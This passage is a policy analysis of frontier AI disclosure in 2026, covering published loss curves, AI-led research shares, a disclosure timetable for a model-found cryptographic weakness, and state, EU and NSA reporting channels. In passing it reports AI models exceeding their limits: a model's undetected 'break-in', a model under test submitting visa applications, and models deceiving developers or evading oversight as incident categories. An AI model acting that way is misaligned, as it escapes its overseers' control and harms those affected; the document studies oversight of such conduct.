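OpenAI reports the loss, which it calls log-perplexity. The test text is a set of OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns follow from the formula, assuming the usual natural logarithm.

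| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

Even these small differences matter, because a model has to understand a lot about a program to predict its hardest tokens. But nobody can tell from these figures which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who had seen the loss fall to 0.76 would have known to expect new abilities, but not that they would be in mathematics.

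Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz inferred from the curve that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. He also noted that pretraining began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3, and that an unreleased model was further ahead. Competitors can't copy OpenAI's method from this, but they do learn that a large improvement in pretraining was possible. Some of the curve's shape may be misleading, since OpenAI had only a small amount of test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that OpenAI's way of measuring had produced the shape.

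### Anthropic's reply

Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for the figures and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own, which it did on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's post. The episode resembles the unravelling that economists predict. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons to respond, since Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he is eager to work on shared measures.

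Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, posted a chart of the losses of the company's models, going back to the first Claude in 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, the chart ended with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors, and its overall capability score was clearly above that of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The chart gave outsiders the company's own measurement of that gap, for which they had previously relied on anonymous sources.

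Kaplan nevertheless objected to basing a limit on loss. Pachocki had suggested that developers commit not to go below certain losses until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), lists Kaplan's three objections.

He first points out that loss doesn't measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

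A developer could also easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. For example, it could leave some source code out of pretraining and train the model on it later. It could also change how it splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 200. If the developer splits the file into 250 tokens, the loss is 0.80 per token. If it splits the file into 200 longer tokens, the loss is 1.00 per token, although the model predicts the file equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix the token problem, but the developer could still leave out code.

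OpenAI's November loss figures are probably fairly trustworthy because no limit applied to them, though a company that wants to impress people might still be tempted to report a lower loss than it achieved. The same measurement could become much less reliable once falling below a limit had consequences, because companies would then have a reason to report a higher loss.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the artificial tasks on which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a related point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could spend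 a pause finding better ways to train and so move faster once it ended.

These objections are much stronger against a limit than against publication. Anyone who sees both the loss and the capability score for each model can tell that o3 was ahead of GPT-4.5. Kaplan himself wants developers to track loss, overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

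Computing power, which some laws rely on, has similar problems. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in a single training run. SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model but also counts later training, so the remark doesn't show that these models fall outside the law. It does suggest that a company can reach the frontier without crossing a threshold based on the size of one run.

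### Measuring how much research AI does

Anthropic has published one figure for the last item on Kaplan's list. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The increase is striking, but the percentage depends on whether the company counts tasks or hours. Suppose Claude leads 26 one-hour tasks and people lead 74 ten-hour tasks. Claude leads 26% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only about 3% of the hours. The share could also rise because cheap AI labour makes it worthwhile to run many minor experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so a new version could change the result even if the work stayed the same.

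The share also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated a speedup of about two times for Anthropic, which is compatible with the 26% because AI also helps with work that people lead and METR's figure covers improvements from any source.

A competitor learns from the figure that handing research to AI has become practical, but not which tasks to hand over or how. The public gets an early sign of the runaway progress that safety researchers worry about. The figure would be more useful if Anthropic published it every month using the same definition and rater version, and if an outside evaluator checked a sample of the ratings.

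Regular publication would also make omissions easier to notice. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have each chosen when to publish their loss curves. If they published every quarter and included all models trained by a set date, they would need to explain any missing model. But a company with a flat curve and an alarming result in cryptography could publish every indicator on time without mentioning the result, so specific findings need their own timetable.

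### A timetable for one finding

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an unreleased model finds an attack on a widely used digital signature method. The attack cuts the work of forging a signature from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{100}$, which is still too many for any existing computer. A post-quantum replacement is available. The dates below are one possible schedule for disclosure, separate from any reporting the law requires of the developer.

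| Date | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Staff record the finding, and the company includes the record in the hash commitment it posts every week | The research team |
| 8 March (day 7) | The developer reports the attack to a government coordinator | The coordinator |
| 31 March (day 30) | Outside cryptographers finish checking the attack and grade its severity; the coordinator briefs major browser, cloud and hardware makers | The reviewers and the main defenders |
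| 15 April (day 45) | The developer and the coordinator publish one notice saying that a weakness exists, which standards it leaves untouched and what to install | Everyone |
| 30 May (day 90), then every 90 days | The reviewers decide whether to name the algorithm, and publish figures on how many systems have moved | Everyone |
| 1 September 2028 (18 months) | The developer publishes the method, unless the reviewers set a later date and explain why | Everyone |

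The developer can take any step early, but only the reviewers can postpone one. They can do so for up to 90 days at a time and must announce each delay. They would name the algorithm once doing so was likely to speed up defenders by a larger factor than attackers. This test follows from the rediscovery model. If someone starts using the attack, the coordinator names the algorithm within seven days. If a credible rumour appears on 20 March, the public notice comes out by 22 March instead of 15 April.

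The companies' actual timing in 2026 may have been close to this schedule. If Anthropic found the elliptic-curve weakness in October, as EconoTimes reported, day 45 would have fallen between 15 November and 15 December, and the US government issued its warning on 2 December. But under the schedule, the first notice would also have identified which standards were safe.

A fixed schedule also reveals the date of discovery, because anyone can count back 45 days from the notice. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to withhold their discovery dates, which a competitor might use to guess which internal model made the finding. Publishing notices only on the first of the month would narrow the discovery date only to a range of a few weeks, but defenders would get the information slightly later.

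The timetable would need to change most for a weakness in a cryptographic scheme that has no replacement, because outside cryptographers would have to design one before a public notice could include instructions for installing it.

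## What do developers tell governments alone, and does it work?

A developer that can't safely tell the public about a dangerous capability can still tell a government, which can check the claim, warn the people who need to act and keep the details secret. California, New York and the European Union require some reports of this kind. But the most consequential reports of 2026, which Anthropic and OpenAI made to US officials about weaknesses in encryption, probably fell outside all three laws. The public knows about the arrangements for those reports mostly from anonymous sources.

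### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is in force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Its Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out one way to comply.

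| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers, with extra duties for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, under a similar revenue test | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations |
| What about internal models | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Similar summaries | Notice that a model has reached the threshold, then a risk report; lawyers dispute whether this covers models that never reach the market |
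| When | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents within 72 hours | Notice within two weeks; risk report by release; first incident report within 2 to 15 days |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
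| What stays confidential | The summaries and incident reports | Broadly the same material | The full reports; the public gets summaries at most |

SB 53 is unusual because it directly addresses models that only a developer's employees use. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of those risks.

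The state therefore receives only a summary of the company's assessment, and nothing if the company has not made one. The summary may also arrive late. If Anthropic had sent one covering Mythos Preview on March 31, California would have received it five weeks after Anthropic's staff got the model and one week before the public heard of it.

Incident reports come faster, but few events qualify. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

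- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur before anyone has suffered harm. The deadlines also start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that searches its records carelessly gets more time than a careful one. Anthropic's staff did not discover a January break-in by one of its models until August.

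California's public-records law does not apply to the reports, though the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the governor, legislators and federal officials. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised totals every year. Because there are so few large developers, the office may struggle to say anything useful about an incident without revealing which developer was involved.

To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, developers may redact the documents they must publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later use that version to check whether material redacted for "security" was only embarrassing.

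New York's main addition is a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. New York's fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

### Models that never reach the market

The EU's notice requirement could in principle give officials the earliest warning, since a model can pass $10^{25}$ operations months before its release. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

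But the Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A company that keeps a model in-house can therefore argue that it has no duties under the Act. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the rules, suggests otherwise if the company's internal use of its own model is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

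The courts have not settled whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. For example, a company might train a large model, never sell it, and use it to produce training data for a cheaper model that Europeans can buy. The AI Office could claim that the Act covers the large model because it looks essential to the product, while the company would call the same work research and development. Pistillo's commentary on the Act sets out several ways it might apply to internal models, and the objections to each.

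Anthropic could probably have complied with all three laws without telling any of the regulators about its December findings. Discovering a weakness in a cipher is not an "incident" under SB 53, because nobody has yet suffered harm and no model has deceived anyone. It might not count as a catastrophic risk either, if the danger is that human thieves will use the method. In Europe, the AI Office would first have to show that an unreleased research model was within its jurisdiction.

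The United States has had no compulsory federal reporting channel since President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, according to the law firm Linklaters. That order had required developers to report, among other things, their plans for training the largest models. In June 2026, according to another firm, Pillsbury, a bipartisan group released a discussion draft, which has no legal force, that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Representative Jay Obernolte has published the text of a draft called *The Great American AI Act*, which refers to "catastrophic risks", as the state laws do. If Congress passed such a law, its effect on disclosure would depend on whether it replaced the states' reporting duties or only suspended them.

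### Voluntary testing under unpublished rules

For now, federal officials see unreleased models because developers agree to show them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving a testing body within NIST, the US standards agency, access to major new models before and after release. That body is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The arrangement has produced at least one clear success. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI reported that it had fixed them within one working day.

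The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opened a second channel on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model, under terms that protect confidentiality, for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

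The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, nevertheless pointed out that an order "voluntary in form" had created a substantial process for reviewing models before release. The process is less suited to models that stay inside a company. Developers can ask for an assessment while a model is under development, but the 30 days count back from a planned release, so they have no starting point if the company plans no release.

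The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not disclose the document, the tests or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted to see "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

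By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to the framework itself, the names of the trusted partners, the terms on which companies join a government clearinghouse for software flaws, and the legal authority for all of it.

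On 30 October the government refused to release any of 30 records about its AI framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. For the framework, officials cited exemptions for classified material, secrets protected by other laws and internal deliberations.

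Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker who saw them could learn which skills worry the NSA most. But it is hard to see how publishing a statement of the government's legal authority would help a criminal.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a two-page agreement on what Trump calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an external auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone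 involved.

The first layer fills a gap because it covers models in training. But the agreement creates no regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The auditors report to the board, and the published description contains no promise that their findings will reach the government or the public.

The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed deadlines with the White House's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their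 work, so a company could meet the December hiring deadline before an auditor had examined anything.

The task force has also asked developers directly for information. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may take such a warning seriously even if no statute backs it.

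### Private talks and a pause

The fullest account of what developers told the government about encryption is the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on Sunday 6 December. It names no sources for its main claims. Reuters followed with a story based on two anonymous sources, which Geo News published the next day as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

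| Claim | Where it comes from | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google have told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption | VandeHei | No named source |
| They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power | VandeHei | No named source |
| The administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models | VandeHei | No named source |
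| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request | Reuters, in Geo News | Two anonymous sources |
| Anthropic has held off since October | Reuters, in Geo News | One anonymous source |
| The NSA may seek security clearances for sensitive work, a first look at significant findings and limits on commercial users | Reuters, in Geo News | Two anonymous sources |
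| The government is right to decide how such research is done | Sam Altman, on a podcast | On the record |

The pause is the best supported of the anonymous claims, although VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied with the request. *The New York Times* had already reported the pause for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Altman's remarks are consistent with it. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide that it gets to determine "who sees what when". OpenAI otherwise referred Reuters to its joint statement with Anthropic. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond.

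The claim about rejected models is much weaker. VandeHei gives no names or numbers and does not explain how officials could reject a model under an order that rules out compulsory approval. They may have asked, and the companies may have agreed. VandeHei compares the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime", which is close to the phrase in Protect Democracy's complaint three months earlier. He still ends by praising the officials' "smart, proactive thinking".

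The dates partly fit what EconoTimes reported about elliptic curves. If Anthropic found that weakness in October, the NSA may have asked for a pause soon afterwards. OpenAI reportedly reproduced much of the result in November, so either its own pause started later or the request allowed companies to check existing findings. Anthropic's lattice papers came out on 30 November, so the pause must have let it publish at least some finished work.

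In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies argued that legitimate cryptographic research should continue. If the reports are right, they had already stopped their own but did not mention it. Most readers would have assumed it was still going on. The companies had agreed the disclosure with officials, who may have wanted the pause kept quiet.

The possible new rules would go much further than a pause. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intended them as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Governments often require clearances for private employees who do secret government work, but rarely for people doing theoretical science. Requiring them for theoretical work would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

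Critics doubt it would work any better now. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts also argue that research controls would harm national security. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate holds for cryptography, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead. But the argument depends on Chinese laboratories working on the same problems, and on American research producing defences rather than attacks that could be stolen.

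### Warning some people without telling everyone

The best reason to tell only a government is that it can warn defenders without telling attackers where to search. The rediscovery model shows how much this could help. In its main example, the chance of harm was 62% with secrecy and 51% with a public announcement. The announcement got defenders to finish in 18 months, but it also sped up attackers.

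Suppose the government instead briefs some organisations in confidence. They also finish in 18 months, but attackers learn nothing and search no faster. The chance of harm to those organisations falls to 30%, while everyone else stays at 62%. If a fraction $f$ of what is at risk belongs to the organisations that the government briefs, the average chance of harm is

$$0.30f + 0.62(1-f).$$

This is below 51% when $f$ is more than about a third. A private warning therefore works best when a few large organisations can protect most people. Browser makers and cloud companies can do this to some extent, because their updates reach billions of users. A hospital that runs its own ageing equipment and was not briefed would gain little. The advantage also shrinks if attackers notice every large company suddenly replacing the same method.

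Governments can do things that a developer cannot. Officials who hear from three companies can see that all three are making progress, which is far more alarming than one company's surprising result. They can also order upgrades to their own networks. According to VandeHei, officials passed on a warning in December, sooner than the companies had expected. A private briefing can thus lead to a public one, but its value depends on how soon that happens, and neither the companies nor the government has published the dates that would show this.

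### An agency that also breaks codes

The NSA both protects codes and breaks them, so a weakness in common encryption is both a danger and an opportunity for it. The US government has a procedure for this conflict, the vulnerabilities equities process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. "Equities" means the competing interests of different agencies.

When an agency learns of a flaw that the product's maker does not know about, it submits the flaw to the process. The NSA provides the secretariat. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest. If they cannot agree, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies decides by majority vote. Its members consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether anyone can fix it. They weigh this against the flaw's value for spying, law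 enforcement and military operations, and against the effects on American companies and allies.

The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, according to an official report. The report does not give the number of flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders cannot work out how often it chooses to disclose. Under the rules, agreements with private partners, including non-disclosure agreements, can also restrict what the government reveals, and developers share models under such agreements. The process was designed for software flaws, and officials have not said whether the December findings went through it.

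Honest board members can still reach the wrong answer if they don't count everyone's losses. Suppose keeping a weakness secret for a year would give the United States intelligence worth $4 billion, but with a 10% chance that criminals would find the weakness and cause $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the government should disclose the weakness. But if two-fifths of the damage would fall on other countries, the expected loss to Americans is only $3 billion, and a board that counted only that loss would keep the secret.

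The NSA's record supports both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s, while designing the cipher that became DES, a US government standard, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that compares how a cipher scrambles pairs of related messages. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret but strengthened DES against it. Academics rediscovered the method and published it around 1990, and IBM confirmed the story in 1994. DES users were protected in the meantime, but designers of other ciphers didn't know they should guard against the attack. The government also approved a key of only 56 bits, short enough that critics immediately suspected the NSA of wanting to search every key.

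Two later cases are just as mixed. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked elliptic-curve certificates, and Microsoft fixed it. But the agency had reportedly kept another Windows flaw secret for more than five years, using it in a tool called EternalBlue. Hackers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. The next month, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and hit computers in about 150 countries. The NSA had warned Microsoft before the hackers published the tool, and a fix was available, but many organisations had not installed it.

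A developer that voluntarily briefs the NSA can limit the conflict of interest, because it can still warn the public if officials delay too long. The rules Reuters described could remove that safeguard. If the research required clearances and the NSA saw findings first, the agency might be able to classify a result before the company could publish it. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers already face the prospect of losing access to their own work this way.

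Developers could also report to a civilian body such as CAISI, which does not spy and whose parent agency writes the encryption standards that organisations would need to adopt. But VandeHei says only the NSA has the expertise and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. If so, a civilian agency could still receive the same report and help decide when to warn the public, while leaving much of the technical work to the NSA.

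### Who is left out

Foreign governments depend on Washington for this information. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the December discovery through classified channels because Britain and the United States are close intelligence partners. Countries without such ties may have had to wait for the public notice, although their banks and websites use the same encryption. American developers also employ foreign experts, who would have to leave the research if a rule required security clearances and they were not exempted.

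Citizens cannot judge what developers and governments give each other. A developer might get a quicker review or official praise in return for its silence, and officials might get early access to a powerful tool for spying. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but there would be none even if it had. In September, 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the testing framework. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts. It argues that a framework known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller ones, and that Congress needs to see it before writing rules.

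Secrets can also leak from either the developer or the government. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worry China could steal the laboratories' cryptographic work. Constantin (2026) writes in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* that the *Financial Times* had found Anthropic and OpenAI still vulnerable to state hackers. Sending a report to the government creates another copy to protect, and the NSA cannot always protect its secrets, as the leak of its EternalBlue exploit showed. A developer can reduce the risk by telling officials which systems to replace and keeping the full method on its own computers, unless officials need it to check the claim.

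### Matching the fact to the audience

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to other developers and independent experts as well as governments. Each audience would get the information it can use, and the most sensitive information would go to the fewest people. Developers could start reporting voluntarily, and legislators could later require it.

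For a weakness in encryption, the method might go only to a government coordinator and a few outside cryptographers. Besides contributing their mathematical expertise, the cryptographers would make it harder for officials to hold back the warning, since independent experts would know about it. Browser makers would learn which algorithm to replace, and other developers would learn which requests their models should refuse. However, a rival developer might also use such a report as a research lead, as OpenAI did with a rumour about Navier–Stokes.

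The scheme still needs someone to decide how sensitive each fact is. If the NSA decided alone, it could classify everything and leave the other audiences with nothing. If developers decided, they could describe a commercial secret as a dangerous one. A workable rule would make whoever withholds a fact explain to an independent reviewer how an attacker could use it. Officials could easily do this for the details of an attack, but would find it much harder for the testing framework's legal basis, the number of models the government has turned back, or the request to pause research.
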